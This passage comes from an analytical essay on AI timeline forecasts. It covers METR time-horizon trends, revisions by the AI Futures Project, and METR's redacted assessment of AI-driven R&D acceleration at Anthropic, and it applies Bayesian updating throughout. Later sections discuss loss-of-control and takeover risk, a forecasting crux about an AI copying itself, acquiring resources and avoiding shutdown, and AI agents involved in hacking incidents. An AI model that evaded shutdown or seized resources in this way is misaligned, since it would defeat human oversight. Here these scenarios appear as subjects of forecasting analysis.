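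Titotal concluded that nobody should base life decisions on such a model. The forecasters answered that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone who starts law school, for example, is implicitly betting that AI won't soon make the degree worthless. The forecasters are right that a rough model can be better than an unstated guess. But this model's median is uncertain by at least a few years, since corrections alone moved it by more than two years.

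### Several curves through the same points

METR's 2025 report had only 11 data points, and titotal found two accelerating curves that fit them almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. Titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story, to show how widely the dates could differ.

| Assumption | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
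|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with AI help | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential growth at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Slow acceleration fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential growth at METR's long-term rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

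The forecasters agreed with this part of the critique, and said it would have been at home on their own blog.

Later measurements have narrowed the range a little. METR's 80% horizon doubled 3.6 times, from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, which METR tested about 13 months after Sonnet's release. Over that period, the seven-month trend would have produced 1.9 doublings, steady doubling every 4.5 months would have produced 2.9, and the superexponential curve without AI help would have produced 3.2.

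If the typical error in such a comparison is one doubling, the result favours the superexponential curve over the seven-month trend by about 4.5 to 1, but favours it over a constant doubling time of 4.5 months by only 1.2 to 1. METR also changed its tasks between the two measurements, which weakens the evidence slightly. So growth has probably been faster than the long-term trend, but it is still unclear whether the doubling time is getting shorter.

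### Grading the scenario's first year

By the end of 2025, the group had replaced the original model, and its forecast dates had moved later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 by dividing actual progress by predicted progress. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or 19% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

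Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall figure of about 65% depends on how they combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so they averaged within each category before averaging the categories. Treating all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In the story, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, it would begin in December 2027, and at 84% in May 2027. They also expect computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, which moves their estimate of the start to mid-2028.

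The time horizon has two grades because the published graph was mistaken. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the original model in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph. A reader relying on the graph would have thought progress was well behind the forecast, even though running the code would have shown it was on schedule.

The forecast also got a low grade for uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the work of people who use it. AI Futures Project said its estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR had not yet published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. By late 2025, the group thought uplift had only just reached the level it had originally assumed for the start of the year. The grade was therefore low partly because the starting estimate was wrong and partly because progress was slow.

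In August 2026, the group raised its assessment from 65% to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. Some of the increase reflected real changes, such as in OpenAI's valuation, which had been rising at 44% of the predicted pace but was now about on trend, according to a comment one of the graders left on Second Thoughts. But the group had also removed older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had lagged far behind, so the increase doesn't measure how much AI progress sped up. A fixed list of predictions would have made the two assessments comparable.

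### The revisions of April and August 2026

The new model forecasts the Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder. A leading AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coders. The table shows the overall medians.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
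| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives four main reasons for the April change. The forecasters adopted METR's revised tasks and added results for three new models. They also shortened their estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Finally, Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

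The update does not give the contribution of each change, but simple exponential growth gives a rough estimate for Kokotajlo. Going from a horizon of 1.5 hours to one of three years takes 12 doublings, so cutting the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months shortens the forecast by 18 months. Lowering the requirement to one year removes another 1.6 doublings, or about six months. On this estimate, about three-quarters of the change came from the doubling time, which rested mostly on new or revised data, and a quarter came from a judgement about the requirement. His actual median moved by only about a year and a half, partly because the full model already includes acceleration.

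That judgement also risks counting the same evidence twice. A strong result for Opus 4.6 had already shortened the estimated doubling time, and Kokotajlo then lowered the requirement too because the model impressed him. Making both changes is reasonable only if he saw something in the model's real work that METR's tasks had missed.

In the August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift. They track uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means no help from AI, and assume that this quantity doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2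 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The present uplift is hard to measure, and the date is sensitive to it:

| Present uplift | Basis | Doublings needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Upper figure in a METR study | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic employees | 2.7 | September 2027 |

METR thinks its figure is too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might have made them work without it. The Anthropic employees may have overestimated how much AI helped them. The doubling time is also uncertain. In the surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means a doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues.

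Kokotajlo found it encouraging that forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave him similar dates. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that existing views may have influenced such choices. All three methods also depend on the same recent surge in AI coding, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

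The update also changed what the dates mean. The earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. All the August forecasts are conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the difference between the April and August dates could therefore come from this change in what was being forecast.

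The forecast dates moved later in 2025, at least partly because of corrected errors, and moved earlier again in April 2026, mostly because of new data. The smaller change in August is harder to classify because it combined new survey and revenue figures with a new method and a clearer condition.

The forecasters' judgements now differ by more than most of these revisions. Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030. Lifland uses the same model and much the same data, but gives only a little over 50% by then and does not reach 90% until October 2070, because he allows more for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. If AI develops without a deliberate slowdown and no Automated Coder exists by April 2030, that will favour Lifland's forecast over Kokotajlo's by about 5 to 1.

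## The November 2026 forecasts that AI research will be automated in 2027

In November 2026, evidence from inside Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts earlier again. Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up. Five days later, the AI Futures forecasters wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

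Anthropic let METR publish its conclusions but removed most of the evidence behind them. Readers can't check the measurement, so they have to decide how far to trust it. They also have to decide whether a speed-up in 2026 makes full automation in 2027 likely.

### What METR examined

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's staff did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves, so they relied on Anthropic's own test results (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

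METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic ended that check before METR had reached a conclusion.

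### The rise in AECI scores

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong thread with redrawn versions of METR's graph, gives the new rate as about 29 points a year. The old rate was therefore about 15 points a year, so a year at the new rate would leave scores about 14 points above the old trend.

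The true uncertainty is wider than that interval, which Brinsa explains covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. METR also tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, most of which fitted the data about equally well. The resulting estimates ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR allowed for some of this uncertainty in its overall judgement, settling on about 2 but noting that it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

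When METR included models from all developers in the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two explanations, which are that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier figures were too low, some of the acceleration is probably not real.

The estimate also depends on Anthropic's rate of progress before October 2025, which METR acknowledges may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20 points a year instead of 15, for example, the recent growth would be an acceleration by a factor of only 1.45.

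Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these unreleased models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October.

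These models also help distinguish a one-time jump from a change in the rate of progress. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from the spring of 2026, scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model that followed it, was only one point above the trend. At that stage, a single jump due to a larger model could have explained the data. Later models rose further above the old trend, so a jump alone no longer fits. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fits the data quite well. In that case, the lasting speedup is smaller than METR's headline figure.

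### An older explanation for the same pattern

The blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different cause in a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), posted after METR's assessment. The record score on the ordinary Epoch Capabilities Index began rising faster in 2024, when companies started training reasoning models. When nostalgebraist separated the companies, only OpenAI had sped up that year. Anthropic's speed-up came in late 2025 and looks similar, with growth steady before and after it but about twice as fast after.

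Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents weren't good enough in 2024. If both companies simply adopted the same kind of training at different times, we would expect this pattern and have no reason to expect a second doubling at Anthropic.

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the assessment, Rodriguez gives the usual reply that a research breakthrough, new data or a hiring spree might have started the speed-up but can't explain why it lasted. OpenAI's faster growth weakens this reply because it lasted too, so a new training method can evidently raise the rate of progress for a long time. METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, because it thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. But it thinks AI had become the main cause by October 2026, and it mostly could not publish its reasons for thinking so.

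### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but much less sure about the rest. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much AI had contributed.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Its interviews were more informative about what caused the speed-up. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason.

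Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, based his estimate on code instead of opinions. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output if each line of code was as useful as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed. That condition is hard to meet because AI-written code may be wordier and people may now write programs that weren't worth the effort before.

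An employee can become 12 times as productive while the company's progress less than doubles in speed. Suppose that half the time needed to build a better model goes into work that AI speeds up 12-fold, and the other half into waiting for training runs that AI doesn't shorten. The total time falls to 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54% of what it was, so progress is 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI made the first half instant, progress would only be twice as fast. To make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, AI would have to speed up the first half 5.7-fold, which is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

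Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's figures to attribute a speed-up of 1.7 to AI. This can be checked roughly: an acceleration of 1.9 is 0.9 above the normal pace, 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, and adding that to the normal pace of 1 gives about 1.7. The table does the same calculation for other values that METR considered possible.

| Acceleration from all causes | Where the figure comes from | Speed-up due to AI if AI caused half | Speed-up due to AI if AI caused 80% |
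|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low value that would not surprise METR | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | Analysis with all developers | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | Main AECI estimate | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 | High value that would not surprise METR | 2.00 | 2.60 |

The AI Futures forecast starts from the 1.7, and much of METR's range gives a lower number.

### Evidence that passed through Anthropic

METR kept control of its conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive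 and could help other companies go faster. He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing.

An invented example shows how much selection can weaken evidence. Suppose a company has ten independent internal indicators, each with a 70% chance of pointing to an acceleration if one is happening and a 30% chance if it isn't. If an outsider picks one indicator at random and it points to an acceleration, the likelihood ratio is 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1. Now suppose the company chooses which indicator to show, and always shows one that points to an acceleration if it has one. It will have at least one nearly 100% of the time if the acceleration is real and 97% of the time if it isn't (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The outsider may see the same graph as before, but the likelihood ratio is now only 1.03 to 1.

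METR was in a much better position than the second outsider, because it saw most of what it asked for before Anthropic removed anything. The redactions therefore left the public with METR's testimony where it would normally have data, but did not distort METR's own view. But according to METR's account on the blog of Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, Anthropic withheld a few items even from METR, and the two Anthropic researchers who helped most with the analysis also collected much of the data. METR also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

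It is hard to say which way Anthropic would want to push the result. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and investors might welcome rapid progress. But Anthropic had promised to have serious security measures in place by the time AI let it make two years of progress in one, so admitting it had reached that point could be costly.

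In August, Anthropic publicly said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa describes a private version in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

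METR has a record of criticising Anthropic in public, which makes its testimony more credible. In its May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but said the report's evidence did not establish this. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

### How the AI Futures Project moved to 2027

Lifland and colleagues compared the speed-up of 1.7 with the forecasts they had made less than three months earlier. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. The speed-up was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

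The model produces many simulated futures, each with different values for uncertain quantities. The forecasters kept only those in which AI's contribution in November 2026 matched METR's figures. Across these, the median date for SAR was February 2027, three months later.

They then added a second condition, that AI's speed-up in May 2026 had been only 1.2, and the dates moved later. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is already fast, because the part above the normal pace grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months. But most of the futures selected using the November figure of 1.7 alone had grown even faster, so the first condition had favored steeper growth than the estimates supported.

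The forecasters also made simpler extrapolations:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Simulated futures that match November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste (skill at choosing what to try), extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extra research speed gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
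| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if AI can speed up AI research without more computing power | some time in 2027 |
| Employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now expect SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI systems will outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and said the modelling might contain errors, but that these were unlikely to change the main conclusions.

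The agreement among the six methods is weaker evidence than it seems because many of them share sources. Benjamin Todd also extended Anthropic's automation figures and projected near-full automation by the end of 2027, but he used the same graph as the AI Futures Project, so his result doesn't independently support theirs. Most of the other methods rely on Anthropic's data or its employees' impressions, and none tests whether the recent trend will continue.

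### When a model is surprised

If a model gave an event less than a 4% chance and it happens, a forecaster can keep only the simulated futures that match it, change the model, or doubt the measurement.

Keeping only the simulated futures that match the measurement is correct if the model is sound and the measurement is exact. METR's measurement is far from exact, so the right method is to keep every simulated future and weight it by how well it predicts the measurement. The probabilities in this table are invented, except for the last row's prior, which is consistent with the model's "less than 4%".

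| True speed-up from AI | Model's prior | Relative chance of METR's result | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2 | 56% | 0.1 | 19% |
| 1.2 to 1.4 | 28% | 0.4 | 37% |
| 1.4 to 1.7 | 13% | 0.8 | 34% |
| Above 1.7 | 3% | 1 | 10% |

If this model is right, METR's figure was probably somewhat too high. Keeping only the bottom row means treating a 10% possibility as a certainty, so every date calculated from that row will be too early.

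The surprise is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident in the model, and thought a speed-up above 1.7 had a 4% chance if the model was right and a 30% chance if it was wrong. If the speed-up really was that large, the forecaster's confidence in the model should fall to about 35% (0.8 × 4% against 0.2 × 30%). The futures that pass the filter all come from this doubtful model, and they contain its least likely combinations of assumptions, which its builders probably examined least.

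Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. That is a serious gap, because different mistakes lead to different forecasts. If the model underestimated how much good coding tools help researchers, the speed-up may level off once everybody uses them, but if it underestimated how well AI systems choose research ideas, the speed-up could keep growing. The forecasters added simple extrapolations and forecast "some time in 2027" instead of February, which suggests that they didn't fully trust the filtered model either.

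### Three explanations and what each predicts

A reader can combine the steps in one calculation. Suppose the reader considers three explanations for METR's result. They initially give a 30% probability to a measurement artefact, with little real acceleration. They give 50% to a passing speed-up, in which a new training method or better tools raised the pace but the gain doesn't keep growing. They give the remaining 20% to a compounding speed-up, in which each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner.

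The first piece of evidence is the steeper AECI trend. The second is METR's judgement, based on private evidence, that AI is now the main cause and that no clear bottleneck lies ahead. The numbers are again invented.

| | Artefact | Passing speed-up | Compounding speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of the AECI trend | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of METR's judgement | 20% | 30% | 60% |
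| Updated probability | 10% | 50% | 40% |

For the first explanation, the product is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.018. The other two products are 0.09 and 0.072. Dividing each of the three products by their sum, 0.18, gives the last row. The AECI trend is evidence against an artefact, but it can't distinguish a temporary speed-up from a compounding one, because both would make the line steeper in the first year. All the evidence for compounding comes from the part that Anthropic redacted.

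Now suppose the reader thinks Anthropic partly selected the evidence METR saw, so METR would have been fairly likely to reach its judgement in any case. The chances in the third row become 40%, 50% and 60%. The reader also suspects that the choice of index favoured a steep trend, and so raises from 30% to 50% the chance of seeing that trend if the acceleration is an artefact. To turn the results into a forecast, suppose SAR has a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if the acceleration is an artefact, 20% if it is passing and 70% if it compounds.

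| | Artefact | Passing | Compounding | SAR by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before METR's assessment | 30% | 50% | 20% | 26% |
| Evidence taken at face value | 10% | 50% | 40% | 39% |
| METR's judgement discounted | 14% | 58% | 28% | 32% |
| AECI trend discounted too | 21% | 53% | 26% | 30% |

The evidence shifts this reader's estimate by 4 to 13 percentage points. Someone who started with 50% on a compounding speed-up, 30% on a passing one and 20% on an artefact would go from 42% to 56% if they took the evidence at face value. So sound reasoning can lead to the AI Futures Project's conclusion, but only for someone who already believed strongly that AI progress speeds up further progress, and most of that belief has to come from somewhere other than METR's assessment.

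### What it takes for a speed-up to compound

Whether a speed-up compounds depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. Suppose the first generation of models took six months to develop, and each new generation makes research 1.5 times as fast but takes more research than the last.

| Research needed for each new generation | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
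| 1.3 times the last | 5.2 months | 4.5 months | 3.9 months |
| 1.5 times the last | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.7 times the last | 6.8 months | 7.7 months | 8.7 months |

AI speeds up research by the same amount in all three rows, but progress accelerates only in the first. A moderate difference in how quickly problems get harder is enough to reverse the result. To predict whether progress will accelerate, a forecaster therefore needs to know how fast problems are getting harder, as well as how much AI helps today. Algorithmic progress was one of the subjects Anthropic redacted.

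METR initially had reason to doubt that Anthropic could speed up much. Ideas get harder to find and progress depends on computing power, so a marked acceleration would probably require a large increase in something else. After seeing the data, most of the team accepted that the acceleration was real. METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information, and it said it was not confident in its assessment. Mowshowitz's statement that there are "no clear bottlenecks in the way" accurately describes what METR observed but leaves out how unsure METR was.

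The way Anthropic uses AI is another reason for caution. Researchers there told METR that AI mainly assists people and can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though staff described early signs that this might change soon. In the earlier example, AI sped up only half of the work, so it could never more than double the pace. For the speed-up to keep compounding, AI has to shorten the other half too, perhaps by choosing experiments so well that researchers need fewer training runs. If the early signs lead to regular contributions of that kind, the case for compounding will be much stronger than it was in November.

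### Objections from revenue, benchmarks and earlier reports

Revenue growth is a check that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Patel asked Paul Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. Earlier in 2026, revenue growth had seemed consistent with AI progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

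A slowdown after that is weak evidence against a real acceleration, because Anthropic has not released Models 2, 3 and 4, so customers can't pay for them. Todd also notes that competition from free models can push prices below what AI is worth to its users. If slowing revenue has a 70% chance under an artefact and a 50% chance under a real speed-up, a reader who was undecided between them would move to 58% for the artefact. Revenue that kept slowing for a year after the new models went on sale would be stronger evidence against a real acceleration.

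Ramez Naam's complaint that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks a computer can grade applies to the AECI too. METR accepts this about its own result. It limits its claim of a doubling to "well-specified tasks" and lists the index's focus on checkable work among the reasons the index could overestimate progress. It also notes that the AECI has at times grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world, so the index could also underestimate progress. The focus on checkable work matters more for the forecast than for the measurement, because SAR requires an AI system that can decide which research is worth doing, and nobody can grade that automatically.

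Anthropic's statements before November are consistent with METR's doubling. The company said in August that it had not reached a factor of 2, but that figure concerned the effect of AI on research, whereas METR's doubling covers all causes. METR's figures put AI's share at about 1.7, which is also less than 2. Anthropic's September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. The later estimates of 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 from METR are close enough that including a few stronger models explains the difference, so they don't show that progress sped up again during the autumn.

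Mowshowitz objected to people being surprised. He had made only minor changes to his views, because the companies had been saying for months that AI was accelerating their work, and public results supported this. He argued that anyone who made a major change in November had been wrong beforehand. His example was the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

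He is right that the size of an update depends on a person's starting view. But he also says that the public models alone could be read as a jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, and that the unreleased models rule this out. This new information gave readers who were undecided between a jump and a lasting speed-up a good reason to update, though those who had already accepted a lasting speed-up had little to learn from it. The attribution to AI was also new, but the public learned METR's opinion and very little of the reason for it.

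### Christiano's one in three

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his personal forecast on Patel's podcast on 16 November. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He meant AI systems that are much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling or competing with. Patel summarised this as superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government.

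The forecast combines a claim about capability with claims about control and harm, and each needs its own support. METR's assessment is evidence about capability. Christiano's estimate of one in three also requires the speed-up to compound, and progress on well-specified tasks to carry over to persuasion, strategy and other work that is hard to grade. Christiano argued that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could acquire the abilities it would need to outcompete people. That may be right, but the AECI doesn't measure it. His estimate is his own judgement, and he presented no calculation comparable to the AI Futures Project's.

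The second claim is that developers would lose control of such systems. Christiano thinks this is quite likely at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems quickly build much better ones. He doubts that any single current method is more likely than not to keep superintelligence under control, and he thinks companies' risk assessment is too immature for them to notice in time that something is going wrong. This is expert opinion about methods that nobody has been able to test on systems that capable. Faster progress makes the problem worse by leaving less time for checks, but a benchmark trend is not evidence of what an AI system will try to do.

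The Indian Express notes that several AI agents were involved in hacking incidents earlier in 2026. Those incidents are evidence that present safeguards sometimes fail, but they are weaker evidence about superintelligence. A superintelligence might be better at evading safeguards, but the safeguards could also be better by then, and Christiano hopes that AI systems will help to solve the problem.

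The third claim is that losing control would lead to serious harm. Asked for the risk that AI takes over or disempowers humanity within the next year, Christiano said it was nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. If we take 15% for the full-speed case, it could be the product of Christiano's one in three chance of superintelligence and two numbers of our own, a 60% chance of losing control of it and a 75% chance that this leads to a takeover within the year.

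Splitting the forecast this way shows which parts of it new evidence can change. If METR's assessment had doubled someone's probability of superintelligence from one in six to one in three, their estimate of the risk would also double, from 7.5% to 15%, even though they had learned nothing new about control or harm. A reader who accepts all of METR's figures can still reject the 15% by disputing the 60% or the 75%. A reader who thinks the AECI trend is an artefact has a reason to expect superintelligence later, but not to expect it to be easier to control.

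## Which evidence would justify revising a forecast

METR's assessment of Anthropic is relevant to how soon superintelligence could arrive, but barely relevant to whether anyone could control it. On either question, people do best to decide what evidence should change their minds before they see it, because those who wait tend to notice whatever supports the view they already hold.

### The expected size of an update

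An indicator is an event that would change someone's forecast. If it happens, the forecast moves one way, and if it doesn't, the forecast moves the other way. The expected size of the update is the average of the two movements, weighted by how likely each is:

expected update = P(yes) × |change if yes| + P(no) × |change if no|

Suppose a reader thinks a fast view and a slow view of AI progress are equally likely, and considers two indicators for the first half of 2027. The dramatic indicator is a company training its next flagship model with no human work. The modest one is the Epoch Capabilities Index rising faster than it did in 2026. The chances in the first two rows are invented.

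| | Dramatic indicator | Modest indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance under the fast view | 4% | 60% |
| Chance under the slow view | 0.1% | 40% |
| Overall chance | 2% | 50% |
| Confidence in the fast view if it happens | 98% | 60% |
| Confidence in the fast view if it doesn't | 49% | 40% |
| Expected update | 2 points | 10 points |

The modest event deserves five times as much attention as the dramatic one. The dramatic event would almost settle the question, but it has only a 2% chance of happening, and the reader learns almost nothing if it doesn't.

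The formula can be simplified. If w is the reader's confidence in the fast view, and a and b are the chances of the indicator under the fast and slow views, Bayes' rule gives

expected update = 2w(1 − w) × |a − b|

At even odds, this is half the difference between a and b. An indicator that is equally likely under both views therefore can't help decide between them, however surprising it is. If AI companies have a 90% chance of becoming more valuable next year under both views, a rise in their value is no reason to prefer either. An event that is unlikely under both views also scores low, because the difference between a and b can't exceed the larger of the two.

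McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, use a related measure based on the log score, which they call the value of information. If p is the old probability and q the new one, the size of a change is

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

An indicator's score is the average of D over its two possible results, divided by the most anyone could learn, which is what an oracle would provide by revealing the final answer. The modest indicator still scores higher, at 2.9% against 1.7% for the dramatic one, but its lead is smaller because the log score gives more credit for getting close to certainty.

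### Two groups look for their cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute used these measures in its follow-up to the 2022 tournament. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not, and asked them to find questions whose answers would change their minds by 2030. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The institute found the concerned group, all experts, through the funder Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

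The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| After eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them gave a reason unrelated to the discussions: policymakers and the public had started to take notice after the release of GPT-4.

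The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that an AI system could, for example, copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more concerned. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without one. But for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Halving the gap would take 13 equally useful and independent cruxes, and real cruxes would overlap.

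An individual could still learn a fair amount. In the report's example, a concerned participant at 25% sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. The participant would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The expected update is 7.5 points, or about 5% of what the oracle would provide. But most of the questions that mattered to one group mattered little to the other. The concerned group cared most about alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend, while the sceptics cared about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power.

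General progress in AI and its near-term economic effects were weak cruxes. The median participant in each group gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Good benchmark scores in 2030 would therefore not surprise either group much.

### Why 2030 was too early

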